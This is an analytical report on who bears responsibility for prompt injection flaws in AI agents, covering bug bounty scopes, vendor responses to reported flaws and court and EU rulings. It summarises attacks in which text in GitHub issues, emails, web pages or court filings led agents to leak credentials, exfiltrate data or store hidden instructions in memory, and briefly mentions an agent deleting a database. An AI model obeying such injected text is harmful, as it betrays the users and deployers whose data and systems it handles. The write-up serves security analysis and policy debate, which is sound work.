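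0DIN, a bounty programme Mozilla started for flaws in generative AI, comes closer by listing prompt injection as a separate class of flaw, with a severity from low to high. The class includes instructions hidden in external data sources. A researcher could therefore report a model's behaviour without first finding a victim in the vendor's own product, although 0DIN can't retrain another company's model.

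The other way to report a flaw is through the application developer. Piao and colleagues point out that researchers may not know which model an application uses, or whom to tell. They recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model provider or name the AI services they depend on and direct researchers to the right policy. Forwarding would work better for a model-level flaw, because a provider that received similar reports from many developers could see the pattern. But it works only if the developer has a reporting channel and the provider accepts the forwarded reports.

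The four vendors' rules therefore treat a company as responsible mainly for the finished applications it sells. When Google pays for a report of an injection that unlocks a door, it does so as the developer of Google Home, even though it also trained the model. By the same reasoning, if the shop built the agent, the shop would have to deal with the effect. The rules are consistent with the application-layer view, but they don't show that it is correct, because they reflect which reports vendors choose to pay for.

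### Whether a bounty suits a flaw that nobody can fix

In 2023, OpenAI gave the standard reason for excluding model behaviour when it said that safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs". A conventional bounty pays for information that leads to a repair. An engineer corrects the faulty code, checks that the attack no longer works and closes the report. A provider can train its model against the text of a reported prompt injection, but an attacker can reword it. The provider would then pay for the reworded version too, even though it already knew that some wording would work.

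The number of reports a bounty can attract strengthens this argument. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software on 1 October 2026 because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google has a separate programme for AI products, but a bounty that paid for any sentence a model wrongly obeyed would be even easier to flood, because anyone could use another model to write thousands of variations.

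But the argument doesn't rule out every bounty for model behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the programme's dangerous biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released, and later ran a similar programme, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Jailbreaks, like injections, aren't discrete bugs, but the companies made them suitable for bounties by setting a fixed target, limiting who could take part and paying mainly for attacks that worked broadly.

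A provider could do the same for injection by publishing ten small test agents, including one that issues refunds, and paying for a single text that hijacks at least eight of them. A successful entry would reveal a weakness that rewording alone couldn't explain, and the provider could use the entry in training. Gray Swan's public competitions already collect attacks on several companies' models, so the idea is practical.

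Google has also run a bounty for risks that it didn't expect to eliminate. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For abuse risks, Google wanted protections that would limit large-scale exploitation. If a bounty can be useful for those risks, the lack of a complete fix isn't enough reason to exclude injection. Like injection, model extraction exploits how a model behaves, yet nine of the ten policies that mentioned it accepted it. Piao and colleagues think this is probably because the vendor's own intellectual property is at risk.

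The main objection to excluding a flaw is that it leaves the flaw untracked. A conventional flaw can receive a CVE, which is an entry in a public catalogue. The entry identifies the affected versions and lets users follow the fix. A report sent to a safety mailbox may not lead to any public record, and confidentiality terms can make tracking harder still. OpenAI (2025) put all prompts and findings from an invitation-only biology bounty for its ChatGPT agent under a non-disclosure agreement. Such secrecy is reasonable for instructions that might help someone make a weapon, but it would be harder to justify for a prompt injection that threatens customers' refund tools.

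However, a vendor can pay for a report and keep it secret, or publish a record without paying anyone, so the objection is a good argument for records but a weaker one for bounties. A CVE stating that a model sometimes follows hidden instructions would be of little use, because the same entry would apply to every model and might never be closed. A shop would learn more from a record of a specific attack, with its success rate against each version of the model and the date of the latest test.

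Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that vendors at least monitor trends in harmful content and share data that outsiders can study, though they don't argue that vendors should pay for reports of it. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incidents they linked to vendors in the sample, but only 5 per cent of vendors placed such issues in scope. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so the 41 per cent figure is probably too high.

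### What policies can't show about repairs

A vendor may fix or reduce a flaw that its reporting policy excludes or doesn't mention, since the policy only describes which reports the vendor says it will consider. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but Piao and colleagues note that the company had patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. OpenAI excluded most model behaviour from its first bug bounty but trained later models to resist injection.

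Accepting a report doesn't guarantee a repair either. Anthropic promises to address confirmed vulnerabilities "to the extent feasible", and may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a security risk in its documentation. A researcher can therefore be paid for a report that results in a warning to customers but no change to the product. When a vendor does change the product, it might retrain the model, add a filter or block one route by which data can leave. Only retraining makes the model itself less likely to obey an attacker, but the policy reads the same whichever fix the vendor chooses.

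Policies also leave out much of what vendors do. Ten of the surveyed vendors ran private bounties whose scope outsiders couldn't see, and many companies test their products internally. To find out whether a vendor repaired a flaw, someone has to follow a report from submission to outcome and then retry the attack on the new version.

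## How vendors answered reported flaws

In a few cases, researchers have published vendors' replies to their reports, so readers can compare what a vendor called a flaw with what it then changed. The most useful case involves one weakness shared by three companies' agents.

### Three coding agents that leaked secrets

Developers store code on GitHub in projects called repositories. Its GitHub Actions service can start a job automatically when someone proposes a change to the code (a pull request) or files a report (an issue). Some projects use these jobs to run an AI agent that reads what strangers have written. The same job may have access to the project's secrets, such as keys to paid services.

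*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) showed that text in a pull request or issue could make AI agents publish secrets on GitHub. Guan, a security researcher, first found the problem in an Anthropic agent that reviews code, then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to reproduce it in agents from Google and from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
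|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the application | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
| What leaked | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | A Gemini key | Four GitHub and Copilot credentials |
| How the vendor classified it | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Accepted the report | First a "known issue", later an "architectural limitation" |
| What the vendor changed | Blocked one command and warned users in its documentation | Added instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
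| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The payment figures come from Guan's account. Lyons (2026) gives the same sums in The Register's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* lists Google's payment as undisclosed. The Register and The Next Web both report that no vendor issued a CVE or a public advisory.

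Anthropic rated the flaw critical but paid very little for it. It told Guan that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The rating reflects what an attacker could gain, and the small payment makes sense if Anthropic thought deployers shouldn't have exposed the agent to strangers.

Anthropic now warns that the agent should review only trusted pull requests, and recommends that a project member approve each job started by an outsider. These instructions are useful to deployers, but they also limit the product considerably, because a project has the most reason to check code for security problems when a stranger wrote it.

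GitHub's first reply is harder to defend. It closed the report, saying the issue posed no significant security risk and that it couldn't reproduce the leak. But GitHub had built three protections against credential theft: it removed secrets from part of the agent's environment, scanned the agent's output for them and restricted its network connections. Guan got past all three and used GitHub's own code to show that the company had meant to prevent the leak. GitHub then reopened the report and paid.

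Deployers also contributed to the risk. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from outsiders' forks, but some projects override this. In those projects, the agent had access to secrets while reading text that outsiders wrote. However, the vendors chose their agents' tools, and Guan argues that a code-review agent shouldn't be able to run commands it doesn't need.

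Anthropic's fix removed one command but left others available. SecurityWeek reports that Guan thought the attack still worked in principle, though Guan had not tried to break the fixed version completely.

Such repairs can be narrow. Microsoft found that a related Anthropic product, Claude Code's GitHub Action, isolated the tool that runs commands but not the one that reads files, so an agent compromised by prompt injection could still obtain a secret key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files six days later.

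Microsoft advised deployers never to let an agent in a workflow like this combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to change things or communicate with outsiders. GitHub's own agent combined all three when Guan examined it.

### A protocol that worked as "expected"

Another dispute that April concerned the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting agents to tools. Programs that offer tools through the protocol are called MCP servers, and an application can start one on its own machine by running a command from a settings file. The security company OX found that in many products an outsider could influence those settings and therefore choose the command.

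OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* traced the problem to the software libraries that Anthropic publishes for developers. OX estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable, and it ran commands on six live platforms. OX wanted Anthropic to make the libraries start only approved programs, which would have protected every application that adopted the new version.

Anthropic declined. According to OX, which is on the other side of the dispute, the company said that the design was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking inputs. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* points out that the only word Anthropic itself put on record was "expected".

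According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the maintainers' main argument was that the protocol needs to be flexible. They argued that a universal standard can't easily predict which programs developers will want to start, so a strict limit might break legitimate uses. Microsoft and LangChain, which makes a popular framework for building agents, also said the behaviour was expected.

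The problem OX reported is mostly a weakness in ordinary software. OX listed ten product flaws and attributed only one, in the coding tool Windsurf, to prompt injection. Hostile text could lead Windsurf's assistant to change its own settings and run a command without the user's approval.

Anthropic's position is therefore stronger than AWS's position on prompt injection, because developers can keep outside input away from a settings file.

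The companies may not all take this precaution. In OX's list, three products had a patch, one had a warning, and the other six had only been reported. Some may have been fixed since, but the list illustrates the drawback of leaving the same precaution to many separate companies. Anthropic could have made the safer behaviour the default and let developers turn it off, much as a platform provider could with its filters.

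OX probably overstates what its recommended restriction would have achieved. One of the flaws it listed was a way around a product's list of approved commands, so that kind of restriction can fail. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considers the technical finding narrower than the headline suggests. OX also sells a product that detects the problem.

### Cursor and the inputs its customers choose

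In December 2025 the security company Mindgard reported that opening a project in Cursor on Windows could run a malicious program stored in the project's folder. Cursor searched the folder for Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code, and ran whatever program had that name without warning the user. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) says the attack required no prompt injection or manipulation of a model.

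HackerOne, which handled reports for Cursor, first closed Mindgard's report as out of scope, then reopened it after reproducing the flaw. Mindgard asked for updates for months and published the details on 14 July 2026. In a public reply, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said it operated under "a shared responsibility model", in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, external content, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring in, and Cursor gives them controls to manage the risk.

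The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* treated Cursor's reply as a denial of responsibility. Cursor made the narrower claim that the report fell outside its bug bounty, which didn't rule out a repair. But Cursor didn't commit to one in the reply, and it played down the risk.

The argument about inputs was weak in this case because a developer who opens a stranger's project has chosen to look at it, not to run it, and may well expect to find something hostile there. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* (2026) adds that Workspace Trust, the control Cursor recommended, was off by default, and that its restricted mode disabled the AI features people use Cursor for. Several other developer tools had already fixed similar flaws by looking for Git only in trusted places.

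Cursor eventually did the same. In August it announced that it had changed how the software finds Git and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. The fix didn't depend on customers choosing their repositories more carefully.

### How far responsibility can travel

The Git flaw didn't involve a model, so Cursor was passing responsibility only to its customers. But its statement also covers prompts, external content and tools, through which injected instructions reach an agent. Cursor often runs other companies' models, as when Claude, running in Cursor, deleted PocketOS's database.

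Suppose a developer asks Cursor's agent, running on Claude, to summarise a stranger's project, and a hidden note in one of the files makes the agent leak a password. Anthropic advises companies that build on Claude, as Cursor does, to restrict tools and screen outside text. Cursor could reply that the developer chose to open the project. The developer would be left with the loss, despite being unable to retrain Claude or rewrite Cursor.

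The MCP dispute is a closer match. According to OX, Anthropic left input checking to application developers. OX names Cursor among the affected applications, and in its statement Cursor leaves the choice of MCP servers to customers. At least on paper, responsibility has moved from the protocol's maker to the application developer and then to the customer.

Anthropic trains its models to resist injection, and Cursor has patched at least one injection flaw. Each can also fairly expect some care from those who use its product, since a customer who connects an agent to a live database increases the danger. There is a gap in responsibility when a customer makes a reasonable choice, such as reading an unfamiliar project, and the model follows an instruction that the customer never saw.

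Public records can obscure the model's role in a flaw. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an attack in which Copilot Chat followed an instruction in the name of a file. Tenable tested the attack with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and found that it didn't work every time. It records the flaw as one in Copilot Chat and mentions the model only as part of the test conditions, so a customer of another application that uses Claude would have little reason to read the record.

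### What Microsoft rejected and what it patched

In January 2026 the engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot. A summary by the security company TecnetOne lists direct and indirect injections that revealed the system prompt, a way to get prohibited file types past the upload filter, and a way to run commands in Copilot's isolated workspace. Microsoft closed the cases because the effects stayed within the user's session and gave no access to anyone else's data.

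Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft couldn't excuse the behaviour as a limitation of all language models. This is a fair criticism of Copilot's quality, since it suggests that Microsoft could have made Copilot stricter by changing the model or adding a filter. But it doesn't show that anyone was in danger, and a few refusals are little evidence that Claude would resist other attacks.

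TecnetOne notes that OWASP doesn't consider a revealed system prompt a vulnerability in itself. The danger depends on whether the prompt contains secrets or the application relies on it to enforce security. Microsoft's decision also matched its bounty terms, which required reports to show "a direct and demonstrable impact on the security of our customers".

Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw called Reprompt about a week later, according to the blog HackingPassion. Varonis' *Reprompt* explains that a single click on a genuine Microsoft link let an attacker start taking a victim's data. Unlike Russell's findings, Reprompt let one person reach another's information.

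The same distinction explains Microsoft's response to EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A single email could make the assistant leak company data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

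Two more cases followed in 2026. Microsoft classed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in the business version of Copilot, as critical and patched it, according to CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. On 18 August, Microsoft patched CoSnitch, which could expose a victim's connected email, files and calendar. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) says Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, so the repair took about eight months.

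Microsoft was therefore fairly consistent in rejecting findings that affected only the person making the request and patching those that exposed someone else. The drawback is that a flaw with no victim can still be an early sign of attacks that harm others. Russell's indirect injection showed that Copilot would obey text in material it read, which is also the first thing an attack like EchoLeak requires.

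### Closing a route or changing the model

A patch for an attack like EchoLeak could make the model less likely to obey the hostile email, or it could stop the data from leaving. Microsoft already had both kinds of defence: a classifier meant to detect injected instructions, and controls on links and on the sites that Copilot's pages could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack got past both.

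Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to do anything, so outsiders can't compare the old and new software to see which defence changed. If Microsoft blocked only the routes by which data could leave, its model might follow instructions in the next malicious email just as readily, although the attacker would need another way to receive the data. Willison wrote in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* that he had seen the same kind of attack in a dozen products.

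CoSnitch is easier to analyse because Varonis described three separate flaws. In the first, a link could make Copilot carry out an attacker's request as if the user had typed it. Better training against indirect injection would hardly help, because the application presented the request as the user's own. Microsoft had to stop the link from submitting the request.

The second flaw let Copilot send what it had found to an outside server. The third was at least partly in the model. When Copilot summarised a web page, it could follow hidden instructions and save them in its long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations. Microsoft could have trained the model to ignore such instructions or required the user's consent before saving anything. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes the patch only as server-side.

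Varonis says that Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all began with one click on a link that looked legitimate. Varonis had already reported CoSnitch when Microsoft released its January patch, so CoSnitch existed at the same time as the flaw that the patch addressed. The sequence shows that Microsoft repaired related flaws separately, but it is little evidence of whether the January patch or any other repair held.

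The other vendors' repairs are better documented, and most changed the application. Anthropic blocked a command and some files, and Cursor changed how it looked for Git. Google's new instructions were the only documented change aimed at how the model responds to hostile text, and they did not change its training or tools. Guan told SecurityWeek that the underlying threat therefore remained.

Changing the application was often a sensible first step, because a developer can block a file within days, while retraining a model takes much longer. Model providers may also use a report in later training without mentioning it, so a vendor whose only documented response is an application change hasn't necessarily ignored the model. But blocking a command in the vendor's product doesn't protect customers who build their own agents on the same model.

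### Who told the users

Guan told Lyons that the lack of CVEs and public advisories was a problem. Guan knew that some projects had pinned a vulnerable version of an agent. Without an advisory, those users might never learn that they should update, or that someone might already have attacked them.

None of the three companies answered The Register's questions, so their reasons have to be inferred from their replies to Guan. Anthropic could say that it had updated its documentation, and GitHub could say that the exposure was a known consequence of its design. These replies help explain why a company might not consider the problem a new vulnerability, but they don't help a project that installed the agent before the warning and has no reason to reread the instructions.

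Microsoft issued CVEs for the Copilot flaws EchoLeak and CoSnitch, although it repaired both on its own servers. Anthropic's agent received no CVE, even though some users had to update the software themselves and so needed a notice more than Copilot users did.

GitHub has a better excuse than Anthropic, because its agent runs on GitHub's own machines and customers couldn't have installed a fix. Still, if customers had known that the agent could publish their credentials, they could have replaced them and checked for misuse.

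A Cursor customer started the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* to complain that the company's site named no fixed version for the Git flaw, although the press had quoted Cursor as saying it had dealt with the flaw on 13 July. The customer's security team needed a statement from the company itself. Cursor confirmed the fix, called the criticism fair and promised to work on how it communicates such issues.

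By then another company, VulnCheck, had assigned the flaw a CVE. *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) rates its severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10. The entry lists only version 3.2.16, the one in Mindgard's published test, as affected, and gives no fixed version. Mindgard says the flaw persisted through nearly 200 releases, so someone who relied on the entry alone could wrongly conclude that a neighbouring version was safe.

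An advisory for a model-level flaw would be harder to write, because no update removes the flaw. But the vendors of the three GitHub agents each had something specific to report, such as which secrets could leak and which settings would prevent it. That injection can't be fully fixed is a poor reason to omit those details.

### How these cases became public

Researchers and journalists chose these cases, and they tend to choose successful attacks and unhelpful vendor replies. Reporters have much less to write about when a vendor fixes a flaw within a week and thanks the finder. OX, Mindgard and Varonis also sell security products, so each had a commercial reason to make its findings sound serious.

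Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses instinctive suspicion of researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. But it takes seriously a demonstration by Zenity Labs, which built a copy of a customer-service agent and got it to email customer data to an attacker. The demonstration showed that such an agent could fail, though it couldn't show that the original had the same permissions and safeguards.

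Failed attacks are even less visible because most reports leave them out, so readers can't tell whether a successful attack took an afternoon or six months. Microsoft does mention that an hour of automated testing against Anthropic's agent found nothing, and that its researchers succeeded only after giving a model the agent's code.

These cases also lack evidence of real harm. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, and Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used CoSnitch. Microsoft did observe people trying injections against AI agents in public repositories, so the threat to coding agents isn't purely theoretical, but its observations don't show how many attempts succeeded.

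Guan's reports allow the fairest comparison of vendors, because one researcher reported much the same weakness to all three. But GitHub's agent had more protections than the other two, and one report to each company can't show how that company usually responds. Measuring that would require each vendor's full list of injection reports, including rejected ones, with the date and nature of every repair.

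## What courts and legislators have decided

A court can disagree with a vendor that describes prompt injection as its customers' problem. So far, courts have mostly considered whether a company is responsible to outsiders for what its AI system tells them, and most have said that it is. No court appears to have decided whether a deployer that pays for its AI system's mistake can recover the money from the model provider.

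### False answers on a company's own website

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said.

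In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

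Air Canada was the deployer, and no supplier of the chatbot took part in the case, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a deployer can pass the cost of this liability on to a supplier. It also doesn't settle whether a deployer can limit the liability by contract, because Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT and the airline didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the ruling doesn't bind American courts.

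In a later German case, the deployer did blame its supplier. A chatbot on the website of a company that sells beauty treatments told visitors that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had that qualification. The company replied that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web pages and other material, none of which contained the false claim.

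The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026, in a judgment available from the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The judges treated the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to communicate with patients. They also held that the company was responsible for its contractor under German competition law. They saw evidence of the company's control in the fact that it had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint, by adding an instruction to the prompt and filtering the German word for a medical specialist. It could have done so before launch, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications.

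That reasoning applies better to a predictable question than to a prompt injection, because a filter on one word won't stop an attacker who can choose any wording. The judges did not decide whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a slanted question.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. The Canadian decision only weakly supports this, since the tribunal found Air Canada careless. The German decision may not be final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

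### Google's liability for its AI Overviews

Google was both the model provider and the deployer in a case about AI Overviews, the summaries it generates above the usual search links. Two related publishers complained about the overview for searches that combined one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview described the company as known for dubious practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention either publisher.

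On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against most of the statements (LG München I, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law usually makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable because the overview made new statements that none of the linked pages contained. It also rejected the argument that users could check the links. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

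The court attributed the overview to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. If a shop's AI assistant runs on another company's model, the first reason would support attributing its output to the shop, and the second would support attributing it at least partly to the model provider. The court didn't say which reason should prevail.

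Vetrugno concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". The Munich judgment doesn't establish this for companies that use someone else's model, but the Hamm judgment supports it for a company that hired a contractor.

Both German courts ordered a company to stop making false statements, and neither awarded damages for lost business. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so an order is easier to obtain than compensation. The orders show who has to prevent further false statements, but they are weaker evidence of who should pay for harm already done.

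A Chinese court reached a different result in a claim for money. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) describes a case in which a chatbot invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the developer. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise. It also held that the developer wasn't liable, because it had completed the required safety assessment, taken the technically possible precautions and told users about the system's limits. This resembles a negligence rule, since the outcome depended on the developer's precautions.

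### Does an AI agent act for its deployer?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that an AI agent acts for the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company is liable for errors by the writers it hires and must honour contracts its human agents sign. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with unreliable software. Schneier and Sanders accept that some AI services would become unprofitable under their rule.

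This is a good argument for protecting outsiders. A customer can claim against the business they dealt with without having to find out who trained its model. But the business shouldn't necessarily bear the whole loss in the end. If an employment agency sent a shop a clerk the agency knew to be dishonest, the shop might have to compensate its customers but might also have a claim against the agency.

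Schneier and Sanders don't discuss that second claim. They ask whether Visa will take responsibility when an AI agent it is developing with OpenAI makes a purchase the user doesn't want, but not how the two companies should divide the cost.

The legal definition of agency also fits software poorly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) describes agency as a consensual relationship between a principal and "another person" who acts subject to the principal's control. A model isn't a legal person and has no money, so the shop can't recover £400 from it the way an employer can in principle recover a loss from a clerk who disobeyed instructions. The shop would need a claim against one of the companies that supplied the software.

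American courts have sometimes held that the supplier may be responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued Workday, which sells employers software for screening applications, for discrimination. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* reports that the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. The court had not yet decided whether Workday had discriminated. Workday is also closer to an application developer than a model provider.

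Another case concerned Perplexity's web browser Comet, which has an AI agent that could use a customer's Amazon account. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet's access on 9 March 2026. The judge found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and Californian hacking laws because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of users' permission. Amazon could bring its claim against Perplexity even though users had put the agent to work.

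### Rulings on prompt injection

In the clearest rulings on prompt injection, courts have punished the attacker. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes a Connecticut plaintiff, Matthew Elliott, who used white text on a white background in court filings to instruct any AI system reviewing them to agree with him. Judge Walter Spader noticed the odd blank space on a paper copy, and on 6 August 2026 he withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. In May a Brazilian tribunal had fined two lawyers 10 per cent of the value of their claim for hiding instructions aimed at the court's AI system.

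These attackers were easy to identify because they were parties or lawyers in the cases. The stranger who sent the refund email may be impossible to find, so a similar penalty would rarely help the shop. As Bush and Gray describe them, neither decision concerns the liability of the AI system's maker. A deployer can be at fault even when it is the victim of an injection. Bush and Gray warn, for example, that lawyers may breach their professional duties if they rely on a manipulated summary without screening the documents or checking the result.

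Claims against model providers are pending, but they concern other failures. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a Californian who alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how reliable ChatGPT's business and legal advice was. According to Zeller, the insurer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is also suing over what OpenAI's product generates. OpenAI supplies the finished product in both cases, so neither is likely to decide what a model provider owes to a shop that built its own agent.

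Such a shop would face two obstacles in an American court. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. The shop would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for reasonable care are still emerging. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as a £400 payment to a stranger, and leave them to contract law.

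Proving fault may not require fully explaining how the model works. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for prompt injection, because every model on sale sometimes follows hidden instructions and there is no accepted limit on how often it may do so. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers bearing a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

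### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on companies whether or not anyone has been harmed. Regulators can fine companies that break its rules, but the Act gives victims no separate right to compensation. The Munich court noted that the Act only lets them complain to a regulator, in addition to any remedies under other laws.

The Act uses "provider" for both the maker of an AI system and the maker of a general-purpose model. A shop that builds a refund agent for its own use can therefore be the provider of the system, while the company that trained the model is the provider of the model. The table lists the duties most relevant to model-level flaws.

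| Company | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and tell companies that build on it about its capabilities and limitations | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | Also carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Maker of a high-risk system | Make the system accurate, robust and secure, and design it for human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
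| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | Same dates |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

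A refund agent for an ordinary shop isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but software that screens job applications is. The maker of the recruiter's assistant will therefore have to make it resistant to outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden instruction in a CV to approve the applicant seems to be such an input.

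The duty falls on the maker of the recruitment system, even if another company trained the model. To partly compensate for this, the Act requires the maker and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes on the maker's duties too.

For refund agents, the Act's most useful rule is probably the one requiring model providers to inform companies that build on their models. But the list of required information, which includes the model's intended tasks, its design and how to integrate it, doesn't mention an attack success rate. A shop that buys a finished assistant also has no right to the information under this rule, because it goes only to companies that build systems.

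The Act's stricter duties for models with systemic risk concern large-scale harm. They require adversarial testing, which could include prompt injection, but don't set a maximum failure rate. Like CoSAI's framework, the Act mainly requires model providers to test and document ordinary susceptibility to injection, though it adds the threat of a fine.

### When the EU makes a manufacturer pay

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Older products remain under a 1985 directive, but a software update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules.

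The EU Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems, including software that customers use over the internet (IAPP, *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, 2024). Liability is strict, but the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

The directive also covers components, which can be intangible. If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. A model inside an application would probably count as a component, so a victim could pursue the application developer, the model provider, or both. Neither company could use a contract to limit what it owed the victim, but they could still argue about who should ultimately bear the cost.

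Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product. The exemption would protect a volunteer who shares a small model, but it may not protect a company that releases an open-weight model to attract paying customers.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other things. A better product isn't enough to prove a defect. A victim could therefore cite a competing product's lower attack success rate as evidence of the safety people are entitled to expect, but would also need other evidence.

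The main defences apply to prompt injection in different ways:

- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** A manufacturer isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. Model providers publish their own injection tests, so they could hardly use this defence. It doesn't help that nobody knows how to remove the flaw completely, because the defence concerns discovery and not repair.
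- **The finished product's design was at fault.** A component maker isn't liable if the product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to the instructions of the product's manufacturer. This is the application-layer argument in legal form. A model provider could say that the refund agent was defective because it accepted any account number, and the victim could reply that a sound model would have ignored the email.
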